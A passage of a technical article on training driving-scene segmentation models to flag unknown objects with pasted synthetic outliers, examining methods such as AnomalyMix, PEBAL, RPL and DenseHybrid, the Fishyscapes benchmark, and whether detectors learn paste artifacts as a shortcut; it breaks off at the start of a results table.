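# Training driving perception models with pasted synthetic outliers

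## The task, the training method and the doubt about it

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as road, car or person. Camera-based driving systems use it to distinguish the drivable surface from objects on it. Research models usually learn the task from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed in German cities, using its 19 classes. An object that belongs to none of these classes, such as a sofa on the road, is called an unknown object, an anomaly or an out-of-distribution (OOD) object.

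Models are commonly trained to flag unknown objects by cutting objects out of other image collections, pasting them into street scenes and teaching the model to mark them. But a pasted object may also have a hard outline, lighting from the wrong direction or image noise from a different camera, and the model could learn to detect these traces instead of the unfamiliar object.

### Why an unknown object can come out as road

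For each pixel, a segmentation model computes one number per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function then turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model's probabilities for the known classes always add up to one, so it cannot label a pixel "none of these". For the pixels of a lost mattress, the best possible output is an even spread over all classes, but the model often doesn't produce one. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a street scene with a tiger that a strong segmentation model labels "person" with high confidence. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a more dangerous case, in which the model mistakes a large rock or an animal for part of the road.

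In *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation*, Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues (2023) attribute the network's bias towards predicting road to class imbalance, since road pixels fill a large part of the training images. The bias is strongest for objects that lie on the road. Ordinary training does little to correct it, because it rewards confident answers on known classes and never includes a pixel for which the right answer would be low confidence.

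### Four anomaly scores

An anomaly score is a number for each pixel that should be high for unknown objects and low for known ones. The four standard scores need no extra training because they are computed from the logits of an ordinary model.

| Score | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | $-\max_k p_k$ | the winning class has a low probability |
| Maximum logit | $-\max_k z_k$ | no class has a large logit |
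| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | the probability spreads over many classes |
| Energy | $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | all logits are low together |

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax score for image classifiers in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) points out a weakness: when classes resemble each other, the model divides the probability among them, so even a familiar object gets a low maximum. The paper therefore proposes the maximum logit, which is the largest class score before softmax normalization. Entropy uses all the probabilities and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when each of the $K$ classes gets probability $1/K$. For 19 classes, that maximum is about 2.94.

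Energy is in effect a smoothed version of the maximum logit. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares one familiar and one foreign picture. Their softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, too close to tell the pictures apart, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. This can happen because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. Logits of 10, 2 and 2 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 5, −3 and −3, but the energies are about −10 and −5. Softmax and entropy therefore discard the overall level of the logits, which often carries information about whether the input is familiar.

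### AP, FPR95 and a worked example

A detector flags a pixel as unknown when the pixel's score passes a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are unknown, and recall is the share of unknown pixels that are flagged. Average precision (AP, also written AUPRC) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies; higher is better. FPR95 is the share of known pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unknown pixels; lower is better. Blum and colleagues rank methods by AP because known pixels vastly outnumber unknown ones, and add FPR95 because false alarms at high recall matter for safety.

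A detector can have a low FPR95 and still have low precision when few pixels are unknown. *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, by Chan, Lis and colleagues, reports that 0.12% of the pixels in its set of road obstacles are unknown. At that share, an image of 2048 by 1024 pixels has about 2,500 unknown pixels out of 2.1 million. A detector with an FPR95 of 1% finds about 2,400 of them but also flags about 21,000 known pixels, so its precision is only about 10%.

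The example counts every remaining pixel as known. In the actual obstacle set, only the road counts, about 39% of the image, so the same 1% false-positive rate would mean some 8,200 false pixels and a precision of about 23%. FPR95 values are therefore not comparable between test sets that score different regions. AP values are not comparable either, because a detector that scores pixels at random gets an AP equal to the share of unknown pixels. That share is roughly 0.3% on the obstacle set but 14% on the same benchmark's anomaly set, where the objects are much larger. Both metrics also count pixels rather than objects, so one large object can outweigh a dozen small ones.

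Zhang and colleagues report results for the four scores, using an unmodified Cityscapes model on real photographs of road hazards. AP is 6.0% for maximum softmax, 13.9% for entropy, 18.8% for maximum logit and 25.8% for energy. Even with energy, catching 95% of the unknown pixels means wrongly flagging 32% of the known ones. A vehicle could not act on a signal with so many false alarms, which is why researchers are interested in training the model on unknowns directly.

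### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed the general method for classifiers of whole images and of text. Nobody can collect the unknown inputs that a model will meet in use. Their idea was to train on stand-ins from some other large dataset and hope that the lesson carries over. The training objective gains a second term:

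$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The left term is the usual loss on known images $x$ with labels $y$. The right term applies to the stand-ins $x'$ and is smallest when the model gives every class the same probability, which maximizes entropy. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the image experiments.

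Training with stand-ins also helped models detect kinds of outliers they had not seen in training. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, average FPR95 on these unseen kinds fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, it fell from 63.5% to 28.2%. The variety of the stand-ins mattered more than their number, and they need not resemble the outliers the model meets later. A classifier of house numbers learned to flag emojis although its stand-ins were all natural photographs.

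The same paper contains two warnings that bear on pasting. A classifier trained with noisy copies of ordinary images as stand-ins memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers. In the text experiments, the researchers had to process the stand-in texts to look more like the normal ones. Otherwise the network could use "easy-to-learn cues" to tell which dataset an input came from, which made it a weaker detector.

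Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) applied the method directly to street scenes in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*. They took 46,751 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, choosing only ones that contain no Cityscapes classes. In each training round, they mixed 297 of these with the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. The model learned to make high-entropy predictions for every pixel of the COCO photographs.

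An unrelated picture can reasonably stand in for an unknown input when training an image classifier, which produces one output per picture. In traffic, however, an unknown object covers only a small part of an otherwise ordinary scene. Tian and colleagues therefore raise two objections to training with whole outlier images. A picture in which every pixel is an outlier has no contrast between known and unknown, which makes the outlier part of the training unstable. It also lacks the street context, which can worsen the segmentation of known classes. Their method, AnomalyMix, instead pastes COCO objects into Cityscapes images.

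Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, had already shrunk foreign pictures to 5% of the street image and pasted them in at random places, so that the model would learn to find outliers in a familiar setting. Their results show that recognizing a foreign picture is a very different problem from finding a foreign object in a street scene. One of their models reached an AP of 99.3% at separating whole foreign photographs from street scenes, but only 46.8% at finding animals pasted into street scenes. Only part of that gap is due to AP tending to be lower when outliers are rarer. They made up about half of all pixels in the whole-image test and far fewer in the other.

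Pasting has since become routine. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) both describe it as a common approach.

### The datasets

Most of the training material comes from three datasets. Cityscapes provides the street scenes, and COCO and ADE20K provide objects to paste into them. A program can cut these objects out because annotators have outlined them in COCO's photographs of everyday scenes and labeled every pixel in ADE20K's indoor and outdoor scenes.

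The real test sets contain photographs of objects that were physically there. Lost and Found has 1,203 test images of small hazards on German streets, taken with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. Many papers use a subset called NoKnown, which leaves out children and bicycles because Cityscapes already covers them. *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes RoadAnomaly as 60 internet images of diverse unusual objects in driving environments. The anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan extends that collection to 100 images with 26 types of object, which may appear anywhere in the picture. Its obstacle track has 327 images, some taken at night or in snow, with 31 types of object, all on the road ahead. The labels for both tracks are private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

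### The doubt, stated exactly

Let $u_i = 1$ if pixel $i$ of a training image shows an unknown object, and $a_i = 1$ if somebody pasted that pixel in. In pasted training data $u_i = a_i$ at every labeled pixel. Then for any anomaly score $s_i$ and any loss function $\ell$,

$$\sum_i \ell(s_i, u_i) = \sum_i \ell(s_i, a_i)$$

A perfect detector of unknown objects and a perfect detector of pasted pixels get the same loss. Adding more pasted objects does not change this, because both detectors label each new one correctly. Greater variety stops the model from memorizing particular objects, but the two losses remain equal, and the traces of pasting may then be the most consistent feature the outliers share. The losses would differ only if the training data included a familiar object pasted in and labeled as known, or a real unknown object labeled as unknown, and the basic method includes neither.

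A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training data but not in the real task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. Geirhos and colleagues stress that a test set drawn in the same way as the training data cannot reveal a shortcut, since the shortcut works there too. A test set of pasted objects has nearly the same limitation for a detector trained on pasted objects. Blum and colleagues, whose Fishyscapes benchmark consists partly of pasted objects, added real Lost and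 Found images to identify methods that detect image editing instead of anomalies.

There are many possible shortcuts. A paste artifact is any trace the insertion leaves in the image, whether in edges, color, noise, sharpness, lighting, scale or position. A boundary cue is a paste artifact along the object's outline. In *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation*, Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018) worried that a detector might pick up traces of resizing rather than novelty, and built a control set of objects pasted at their original size. Hendrycks and colleagues, in the 2019 paper that introduced the maximum logit, list edges, orientation and lighting as cues that make the task trivial. Zhang and colleagues add camera differences, since COCO and Cityscapes each have a recognizable style and a network can separate them by style alone.

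The training data therefore permit a shortcut. Whether a given network takes it has to be tested, and a network may rely on it only partly, because it can combine evidence from the object with evidence from the edge.

### Three tests

The most direct test is to cut a familiar object, such as a car, out of one Cityscapes image, paste it into another, and see whether its anomaly score rises. A detector of unknown objects should keep the score low. If the score rises, paste artifacts are enough to set off the detector. That would not show that artifacts are necessary to set it off, and a detector that raises false alarms on pasted cars may still find every real unknown object, such as a mattress.

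The test needs a car of the proper size standing on the road, because a detector could reasonably mark a floating or oversized car. The score also has to rise more than it does in a model without outlier training, since that model may be uncertain at hard edges too. If the score stays low, the result shows only that the detector did not react to the artifacts that were present. A car from another Cityscapes image has a cut edge but no foreign camera style, so it can't test for a reaction to style. The detector may also react to an artifact only when it appears with an unfamiliar object, which a pasted car would not reveal.

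Another approach changes the training data but not the test. Researchers remove one artifact, for example by blending the edges or matching the colors, then retrain the model and measure how well it detects real unknowns. Zhang and colleagues did this for camera style. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024) compares pasted objects with inpainted ones, which a generative model draws into the scene to fit their surroundings. If detection improves, the artifact was probably keeping the model from learning something more useful, though the improvement doesn't show how much the old detector relied on it. If nothing changes, the artifact may have been harmless, or the network may have switched to another one that remained. Detection may also get worse, since real objects have outlines too, and a model that never sees a crisp edge on an outlier may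 lose a useful cue.

The effect of paste edges is hard to isolate because the alternatives to pasting change other things too. The whole-image training of Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk has no paste edges, but it also lacks the street context and keeps the foreign camera style, so comparing it with pasting would mix all three effects. Inpainting changes the edges, the lighting and the objects themselves at once.

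Finally, researchers can test the detector on real unknown objects, which have no paste edge. If the model had learned only to detect paste artifacts, its outlier training would not help here. So if it does clearly better than the same network without that training, the extreme form of the doubt is wrong, and the model has learned something that carries over to real objects. The result doesn't show what the model has learned. On a test set that scores only the road, a detector can do well by marking anything that does not look like asphalt, which is useful in a car but is not recognition of unknown objects. The model may also still rely partly on paste artifacts, because a detector that gives them some weight can still find real objects, though less reliably than it otherwise could.

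Failure on real objects is even harder to interpret, because either the shortcut or a domain shift could explain it. A domain shift is a change of camera, place, weather or scene type between training and test images that has nothing to do with the object. Lost and Found is better than RoadAnomaly for detecting a shortcut, since its camera matches that of Cityscapes. In RoadAnomaly the cameras and places differ as well, so a detector may fail because the whole street looks unlike those in its training images.

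## Pasting COCO objects into Cityscapes: the AnomalyMix recipe

Early pasted outliers were small rectangular pictures rather than cut-out objects. In 2019 Bevandić and colleagues took theirs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs sorted by the object they show. ImageNet has boxes around some of its objects but no outlines, so they pasted either the whole picture or the contents of the box. Some of this material was not really an outlier, because ImageNet includes cabs and streetcars, and its backgrounds are full of buildings, roads and sky. Bevandić and colleagues accepted these errors because about half of every training batch was street images, which they expected to outweigh the mistakes.

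In their tests, a network trained on whole ImageNet pictures alongside street scenes reached an AP of only 2.9% at finding animals in street scenes. When they pasted the pictures into the street scenes instead, AP rose to 46.0%. They argued that a model trained without any borders between known and unknown regions cannot locate one later. But they had also pasted in the test animals, so a network that had only learned to detect pasted material would have improved too.

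In 2020, Chan and colleagues went back to using whole pictures as outliers, this time from COCO. They used the ordinary outlier exposure loss, weighted 0.9 on the COCO pictures and 0.1 on the street scenes. The higher weight on the COCO pictures partly makes up for how few of them there were. Four rounds of retraining were enough.

Tian and colleagues then replaced the whole pictures with cut-out objects. Their method, AnomalyMix, produces training images for their detector, PEBAL (pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning). They argue that pasting makes training more stable and preserves the street context, but their evidence is thin. Every variant in their comparison of losses trains on AnomalyMix images, so none isolates the effect of pasting. The closest test compares their simplest variant, which maximizes entropy on pasted objects, with the whole-image method of Chan and colleagues.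 On Lost and Found, the pasting variant reaches an AP of 69.0% and the whole-image method 71.2% with the same type of network. The two also differ in how much of the network they retrain, so this comparison doesn't isolate pasting either, but it gives no sign that pasting alone improved detection.

*Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) measured how much each method reduces segmentation accuracy on the known classes. The metric was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap of the predicted and labeled regions by their combined area and averages over the classes. PEBAL lost 1.27 points on the Cityscapes test images, and whole-image training lost 0.95. Tian and colleagues had reported a smaller loss for PEBAL, between 0.2 and 0.7 points.

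### The steps

1. **Filter.** Discard every COCO picture that contains a Cityscapes class, such as a person, car or traffic light. Chan and colleagues also dropped pictures less than 480 pixels high or wide. Tian and colleagues excluded objects that appear in their test sets too, and sampled 297 pictures from the rest.
2. **Cut.** Take the object out along the mask that COCO's annotators drew.
3. **Scale.** Resize it. Tian and colleagues mention "a range of transformations" without listing them. Liu and colleagues, who follow the same procedure, multiply the COCO picture's size by 0.1, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, chosen at random.
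4. **Place.** Put the object at a random position. Liu and colleagues apply no rule about what it may overlap, so it can land on the road, across a parked car or in the sky.
5. **Overwrite.** Replace the street's pixels with the object's pixels, and the street's labels with the label "unknown".

The filter matters because any COCO car it misses is pasted into the training data and labeled unknown, while ordinary cars are labeled known. Only paste artifacts separate the two groups, so these examples train the network directly to detect the artifacts. The cabs in ImageNet may have had this effect in 2019.

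Liu and colleagues write the last step as a formula:

$$x^{\text{mix}} = (1-m)\odot x^{\text{street}} + m\odot x^{\text{COCO}}, \qquad y^{\text{mix}} = (1-m)\odot y^{\text{street}} + m\odot y^{\text{COCO}}$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label map, and $\odot$ is pixelwise multiplication. The mask $m$ is 1 on the object and 0 everywhere else, so each pixel comes entirely from one image or the other. If the red value is 90 on the asphalt and 160 on the object, it jumps from 90 to 160 between neighboring pixels. A camera would usually record some intermediate values there, because the lens spreads the light slightly and a pixel on the outline receives light from both sides.

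### One pasted suitcase

Liu and colleagues train on street crops of 700 by 700 pixels. The table gives the size, in such a crop, of a suitcase that fills a rectangle of 240 by 320 pixels in its COCO photograph, at each of their scales. "Edge pixels" are the suitcase pixels that touch the street.

| Scale | Size in pixels | Pasted pixels | Edge pixels | Edge share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 × 32 | 768 | 108 | 14.1% |
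| 0.125 | 30 × 40 | 1,200 | 136 | 11.3% |
| 0.25 | 60 × 80 | 4,800 | 276 | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 120 × 160 | 19,200 | 556 | 2.9% |
| 0.75 | 180 × 240 | 43,200 | 836 | 1.9% |

At a scale of 0.25, the suitcase covers about 1% of the crop. A giraffe of the same area would have a longer outline and so more edge pixels. But most pasted pixels lie inside the outline, so a detector that marked only the edge pixels would miss most of the object.

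However, the edge is more available to the network than the pixel counts suggest, because the network does not classify each pixel separately. In Liu and colleagues' network, the main features of a 700-pixel crop sit on a grid of 88 by 88 cells, so each cell covers about 8 by 8 pixels. The smallest suitcase spans roughly 3 by 4 cells, and 10 of those 12 lie along its border. For a suitcase pasted at a scale of 0.25, about 32 of 80 cells do. Each cell also takes in information from well beyond the pixels it covers. A network could therefore detect the outline and fill in the middle, and the loss would be just as low as if it had recognized an unfamiliar suitcase.

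### What the loss does to the pasted pixels

Suppose that before outlier training the network gives a suitcase pixel a 95% probability of being road and divides the rest evenly over the other 18 classes. The uniform-prediction loss of Chan and colleagues, $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$, is then 5.58, against a minimum of 2.94 when all classes are equally probable. Its derivative with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - 1/K$, so a training step lowers the road logit strongly and raises each of the others slightly. These changes add up to zero, so the loss evens out the logits without lowering their average.

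An energy loss does push it down, because raising the energy $E$ lowers every logit in proportion to its class's probability. PEBAL uses two thresholds:

$$\ell_{\text{known}} = \max(0,\,E+12)^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{pasted}} = \max(0,\,-6-E)^2$$

Known pixels should end up with energies below −12 and pasted ones with energies above −6. For a pixel with an energy of −10, the loss is 4 if the pixel is known and 16 if it is pasted.

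PEBAL's third ingredient is abstention. Tian and colleagues add a class $K+1$, which means "none of the known classes". For a pixel with label $y$ the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{abstain}} = -\log\Big(p_y + \frac{p_{K+1}}{a}\Big), \qquad a = E^2$$

(Their paper uses logits instead of probabilities, but a logarithm needs a positive argument and logits can be negative.) $a$ is the penalty for abstaining. On a known pixel, putting all the probability on the additional class gives a loss of $\log a$, which is 4.97 at an energy of −12 but only 3.58 at −6. The loss from abstaining is therefore smaller where the energy already suggests something unfamiliar. A pasted pixel has the label $K+1$, and its loss falls when $p_{K+1}$ rises or $a$ shrinks, so this term also pushes the energy up. Earlier abstention methods used one fixed penalty for all inputs.

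Two small loss terms push neighboring pixels toward similar energies and keep high scores rare. At inference, the anomaly score is the slightly blurred energy over the known classes. The additional class is used only in training.

On Lost and Found, changing the loss but not the pasting raised AP by about nine points. AP was 69.0% with entropy, 70.2% with the energy loss alone, and 72.7% with abstention at a fixed penalty. Energy and abstention together gave 77.2%, and adding the two small terms brought it to 78.3%.

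In PEBAL, Tian and colleagues also train only the final classification block, which has 1.3 million parameters, whereas Chan and colleagues retrain 137.1 million. This limits what the detector can learn from paste artifacts, because the last block can use only what the earlier layers pass on, and those layers were trained to segment ordinary streets. They surely preserve sharp edges but may discard faint differences in image noise.

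### RPL: leaving the original network alone

Liu and colleagues freeze the entire segmentation network and attach a new module to it. Their detector, RPL (residual pattern learning), computes

$$\hat z = h\big(g(f(x)) + r(f(x))\big)$$

where $f$ extracts features from the image, $g$ gathers context at several scales and $h$ turns the result into class scores. Only $r$, the new module, learns. It can change the prediction only by adding something to the features that $h$ receives. The vehicle still takes its segmentation from the unmodified path $h(g(f(x)))$, which is why the known classes lose no accuracy.

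On known pixels, $r$ should change nothing, so the training target is the class the frozen network predicts, and a further term penalizes any change in entropy. On pasted pixels, the loss is $0.05 \cdot \max(-E, 0)$, which falls to zero when the energy $E$ rises to zero. If all 19 logits are equal, that happens when each is about −2.94. This loss needs no thresholds, and Liu and colleagues found it better than PEBAL's two-threshold loss at detecting small obstacles.

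They also trained $r$ as a standalone classifier, without adding its output to the frozen network's features. On real Lost and Found objects, AP fell from 56.9% to 32.6% and FPR95 rose from 4.5% to 17.2%. Apparently the detector generalizes much better when it has to represent "unknown" as a lack of support for the known classes.

RPL also uses a contrastive loss, which draws together the features of pixels with the same label and pushes apart the features of pixels with different labels. Some of these pixels come from street scenes with pasted objects and others from complete COCO photographs, in which the objects count as unknown and the background counts as known. Shortcuts such as detecting cut edges or COCO's camera style would not do well on all of these pairs, because the unknown objects in the complete photographs have no cut edges and the known background has the same COCO style.

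Adding the COCO photographs to the street scenes in the contrastive loss raised AP from 77.8% to 88.6% on the validation images of SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, and from 67.4% to 70.6% on real Lost and Found objects. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to the greater variety of surroundings, but a weaker shortcut would have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The larger gain was also measured on only ten images.

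### DenseHybrid: objects from ADE20K

*DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) takes its objects from ADE20K. It resizes an ADE20K picture to 768 pixels, takes a random 384-pixel crop and pastes two objects from that crop at random positions onto a street crop, which is 768 by 768 pixels for one of its two networks. It then fine-tunes the network on these mixtures for ten rounds.

Their anomaly score has two parts. A small additional output, the outlier head, estimates the probability $P_{\text{out}}$ that a pixel comes from the outlier dataset. The other part is the energy, which they interpret as a measure of how improbable the pixel is under the street data:

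$$s = \log P_{\text{out}} + E$$

The loss on a pasted pixel is $-\beta s$, with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.03, so training raises the score directly. On known pixels, the network learns the correct class and a low $P_{\text{out}}$. These pixels have no separate energy term, because learning the correct class already raises a logit and so tends to lower the energy.

Grcić and colleagues tested the parts separately on real Lost and Found objects. The outlier head alone had an AP of 42.9% and an FPR95 of 42.1%. Energy alone had 60.5% and 7.4%, and the two combined had 63.8% and 6.1%. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained their module as a separate classifier. In both cases, an output trained only to tell pasted pixels from the rest did much worse on real objects than a score computed from the known-class logits.

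Reliance on paste artifacts could explain this, since the outlier head can use any feature that identifies pasted pixels. Grcić and colleagues offer another explanation, that a classifier of this kind fails on any outlier unlike those it trained on. Their results on Fishyscapes Static, whose objects are also pasted, somewhat favor the second explanation. The outlier head had a lower AP than the energy score there too (47.8% against 54.2%), although detecting pasting well should have helped it. But the benchmark blends its objects into the scene, so the artifacts are not quite the same as in training.

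### How pasted pixels differ from their surroundings

*Synthetic outlier generation for anomaly detection in autonomous driving* (Bikandi, Velez and colleagues, 2023) lists several signs that give away the pasted objects in DenseHybrid's training images: mismatched colors, sharp edges, rectangular patches and placement in uninteresting parts of the picture. Going through the recipe step by step reveals more.

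| Paste artifact | What causes it |
|---|---|
| Hard outline | The mask is all or nothing, so no pixel mixes object and street |
| Fringe of old background, or missing thin parts | The cut follows an annotator's approximate outline |
| Straight sides | The source photograph or a crop cut the object off; some versions paste whole rectangles |
| Color and contrast | The source picture comes from another camera with other processing |
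| Noise and compression | The source camera and file format differ, and shrinking averages noise away |
| Sharpness | A shrunken close-up has crisper detail than a distant object seen through the Cityscapes camera |
| Lighting and shadow | The object keeps its original light, and the cut leaves its shadow behind |
| Viewpoint | The source photographer did not stand where a car's camera sits |
| Size | The scale is random and ignores the distance to that part of the street |
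| Position | Random placement can leave the object floating or stuck to a building |
| Overlap | Overwriting always puts the object in front, never partly behind a car or pole |

The first three are boundary cues. The others affect the inside of the object or its relation to the scene, so smoothing the outline would not remove them. Rectangles are a particular problem for the ADE20K variant. According to Bikandi and colleagues, DenseHybrid pastes rectangles half the time and cut-out shapes the other half.

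In 2018 Bevandić and colleagues built a test set by copying an object from a street photograph and pasting it elsewhere in the same photograph, without resizing or any other processing. The pasted patch has a hard outline, an odd position and perhaps the wrong light, but its camera, noise and compression match the rest of the image. In the examples they show, none of their detectors marked the pasted patches, so a hard edge and an odd position were evidently not enough to trigger them. A network trained with AnomalyMix might behave differently, because training on pasted objects may teach it to detect such edges.

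### Which choices matter

Tian and colleagues varied how many COCO classes they took objects from. With a single class, which could be as irrelevant to traffic as dining tables or clocks, PEBAL averaged 53.6% AP on the real objects of Fishyscapes Lost and Found. With three quarters of the classes it averaged 57.9%, a small difference given that results varied by about three points between random selections. With 5% of the outlier samples, drawn from all the classes, it reached 54.3%. The same network without outlier training reached 16.1%.

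This is surprising, because variety mattered a great deal in the original outlier exposure experiments on whole images. Artifacts shared by all pasted objects may be part of the reason, since a network can learn them from clocks as well as from anything else, but they can't alone explain a rise from 16% to 54% on objects that were not pasted. More likely, PEBAL's last block learns to keep high logits for pixels that closely match a street class, and almost any foreign object can serve as a counterexample.

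Chan and colleagues also tried outliers without paste artifacts. Cityscapes has a void class for things that fit none of its training classes, and the same camera captured these objects along with everything else. Training on them helped the network recognize other void objects in Cityscapes, but AP on Lost and Found fell from 46% to 17%. Chan and colleagues blame a lack of variety. PEBAL's result with one class makes that harder to believe, though the two methods differ in many ways. Chan and colleagues also noticed that entropy rose on many known pixels, perhaps because the void regions look too much like ordinary street scenery.

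None of these papers compares COCO with ADE20K while keeping everything else the same. In 2019, Bevandić and colleagues compared pasting whole ImageNet pictures with pasting only the contents of the object boxes. With only the boxes, AP on pasted animals barely changed, from 46.0% to 46.8%, but mIoU on known classes rose from 43.7% to 47.2%. The removed backgrounds were full of road, sky and vegetation labeled as unknown. None of the papers reports an experiment that varies only object size or only the number of objects per image.

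Bikandi and colleagues tested where to paste objects, using DenseHybrid with a slightly modified loss. They removed every training image with a pedestrian from SHIFT, a dataset of computer-generated street scenes, so that pedestrians could serve as the unknown objects in the test. They then pasted ADE20K objects into the remaining training images. Pasting only below the horizon raised AP from 19.2% to 23.9%, the largest gain from any single change. Removing known classes from ADE20K raised it to 22.0%, although that left only 487 of about 20,000 images. Dropping the rectangles raised it to 20.7%.

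The placement result depends on the test objects being pedestrians, who stand on the ground. In StreetHazards, another simulated dataset, unknown objects also appear higher up, and Bikandi and colleagues dropped the horizon rule there because results were slightly better without it. Pasting photographs of real objects into rendered streets also exaggerates the difference in style.

The other three changes softened the edges or matched the colors, and none of them improved AP by itself. All six together raised it to 34.0%, a gain of 14.8 points, although the separate effects add up to only about 7. The table has one result per variant, so some of this may be chance. But we would expect this pattern if a network that can no longer use one paste artifact relies on the others.

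## Fishyscapes: a test set that is itself made by pasting

Blum and colleagues released Fishyscapes in 2019 as a public benchmark for finding unknown objects in street scenes. Two of its three parts consist of street photographs with objects pasted into them. Researchers who train detectors on pasted objects often report results on Fishyscapes, so a detector could learn to recognize traces of pasting in training and then use the same traces to find objects in the test.

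### How the test images are made

Fishyscapes Static takes its backgrounds from the Cityscapes validation photographs and its objects from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. Blum and colleagues use twelve Pascal classes that Cityscapes lacks, including cows, sofas, bottles and airplanes. They discard objects that are very small or cut off by the edge of the source photograph. A program then chooses a random size and position for each object. It keeps objects off the hood of the camera car and places mammals more often in the lower half of the picture, and birds and airplanes more often in the upper half. Blum and colleagues set no other rules about position because they wanted almost every pixel to have a similar chance of being unknown, so a cow can appear on the front of a building.

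The test set has 1,000 images with hidden labels. The public validation set has only 30 images, with different objects, so that nobody can tune a detector to how the benchmark sizes, places and adjusts objects. Blum and colleagues also add synthetic fog to some images, because the original Cityscapes photographs are public and a cheating program could otherwise find the object by comparing the two versions. They describe adding the fog only to the known pixels, which would leave the object clear in a foggy street and create another paste artifact.

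Fishyscapes Web tests whether detectors work on more than a fixed set of objects. A script searches the internet for recently uploaded pictures with transparent backgrounds, using a list of keywords that changes over time. The only manual step is removing unsuitable pictures, such as those with decorative borders. Participants submit a program instead of its predictions, so the organizers can run it on objects collected after the submission. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that Static and Lost and Found have public validation images, while Web is completely withheld.

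Web images vary more in color and quality than Pascal VOC images, so Blum and colleagues process them more heavily. They improved this processing between the March and June 2019 editions.

| Step | What it adjusts | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth the mask at its border | Hard outline | Yes | Yes |
| Shift brightness toward that of the covered pixels | Exposure | Yes | Yes |
| Match the street image's color histogram | Color | A different color adjustment | Yes |
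| Add color noise | Image noise | Yes | Yes |
| Add radial motion blur | Sharpness, as if the car were driving forward | No | Yes |
| Blur according to position in the image | Sharpness, as if the object were at that distance | No | Yes |
| Add glow | Missing overexposure | No | Yes |

Smoothing lets the mask $m$ in the AnomalyMix formula take values between 0 and 1 along the border. Where $m = 0.5$, asphalt with a red value of 90 and an object with a red value of 160 mix to 125, much as they might in a real photograph.

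None of these steps changes the direction of the light on the object, adds a shadow or puts the object partly behind a parked car. Hendrycks and colleagues criticized the benchmark for this in 2019. They drew arrows on a Fishyscapes image to show that light falls on the pasted object and the street from different directions, and pointed out that existing programs for detecting manipulated photographs are good at finding such edits. Their own test set, StreetHazards, inserts 3D models into a driving simulator and renders the whole scene, so the lighting is consistent. But the street is then artificial too, and textured 3D models are much harder to obtain than photographs of varied objects.

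### The March and June 2019 editions

The improved processing gave Blum and colleagues an accidental experiment, since they ran the same detectors on both editions. Their best detector on the March edition measures how unusual the segmentation network's internal features are. These features, called embeddings, are lists of numbers that describe each part of the image at a given layer. For each layer $l$, a second network learns the probability density $p_l$ of the embeddings $z_l$ in ordinary Cityscapes images. The anomaly score is

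$$s = \min_l \big[-\log p_l(z_l) - c_l\big]$$

where $c_l$ is the average of $-\log p_l$ over the training embeddings, which makes the layers comparable. Taking the minimum means that a pixel gets a high score only if its embedding is improbable at every layer used. The detector has no outlier training at all.

The void classifier is trained on outliers, but these are the void regions of ordinary Cityscapes images rather than pasted objects. It learns them as an additional class.

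The table gives AP in percent for these two detectors and several others. "Nearest neighbors" compares each embedding with the most similar ones from the training images. Bayesian DeepLab repeats its prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the predictions differ. Dirichlet DeepLab also trains on the unlabeled parts of Cityscapes, but learns to give them a flat distribution over class probabilities.

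| Detector | Web, March | Web, June | Static | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
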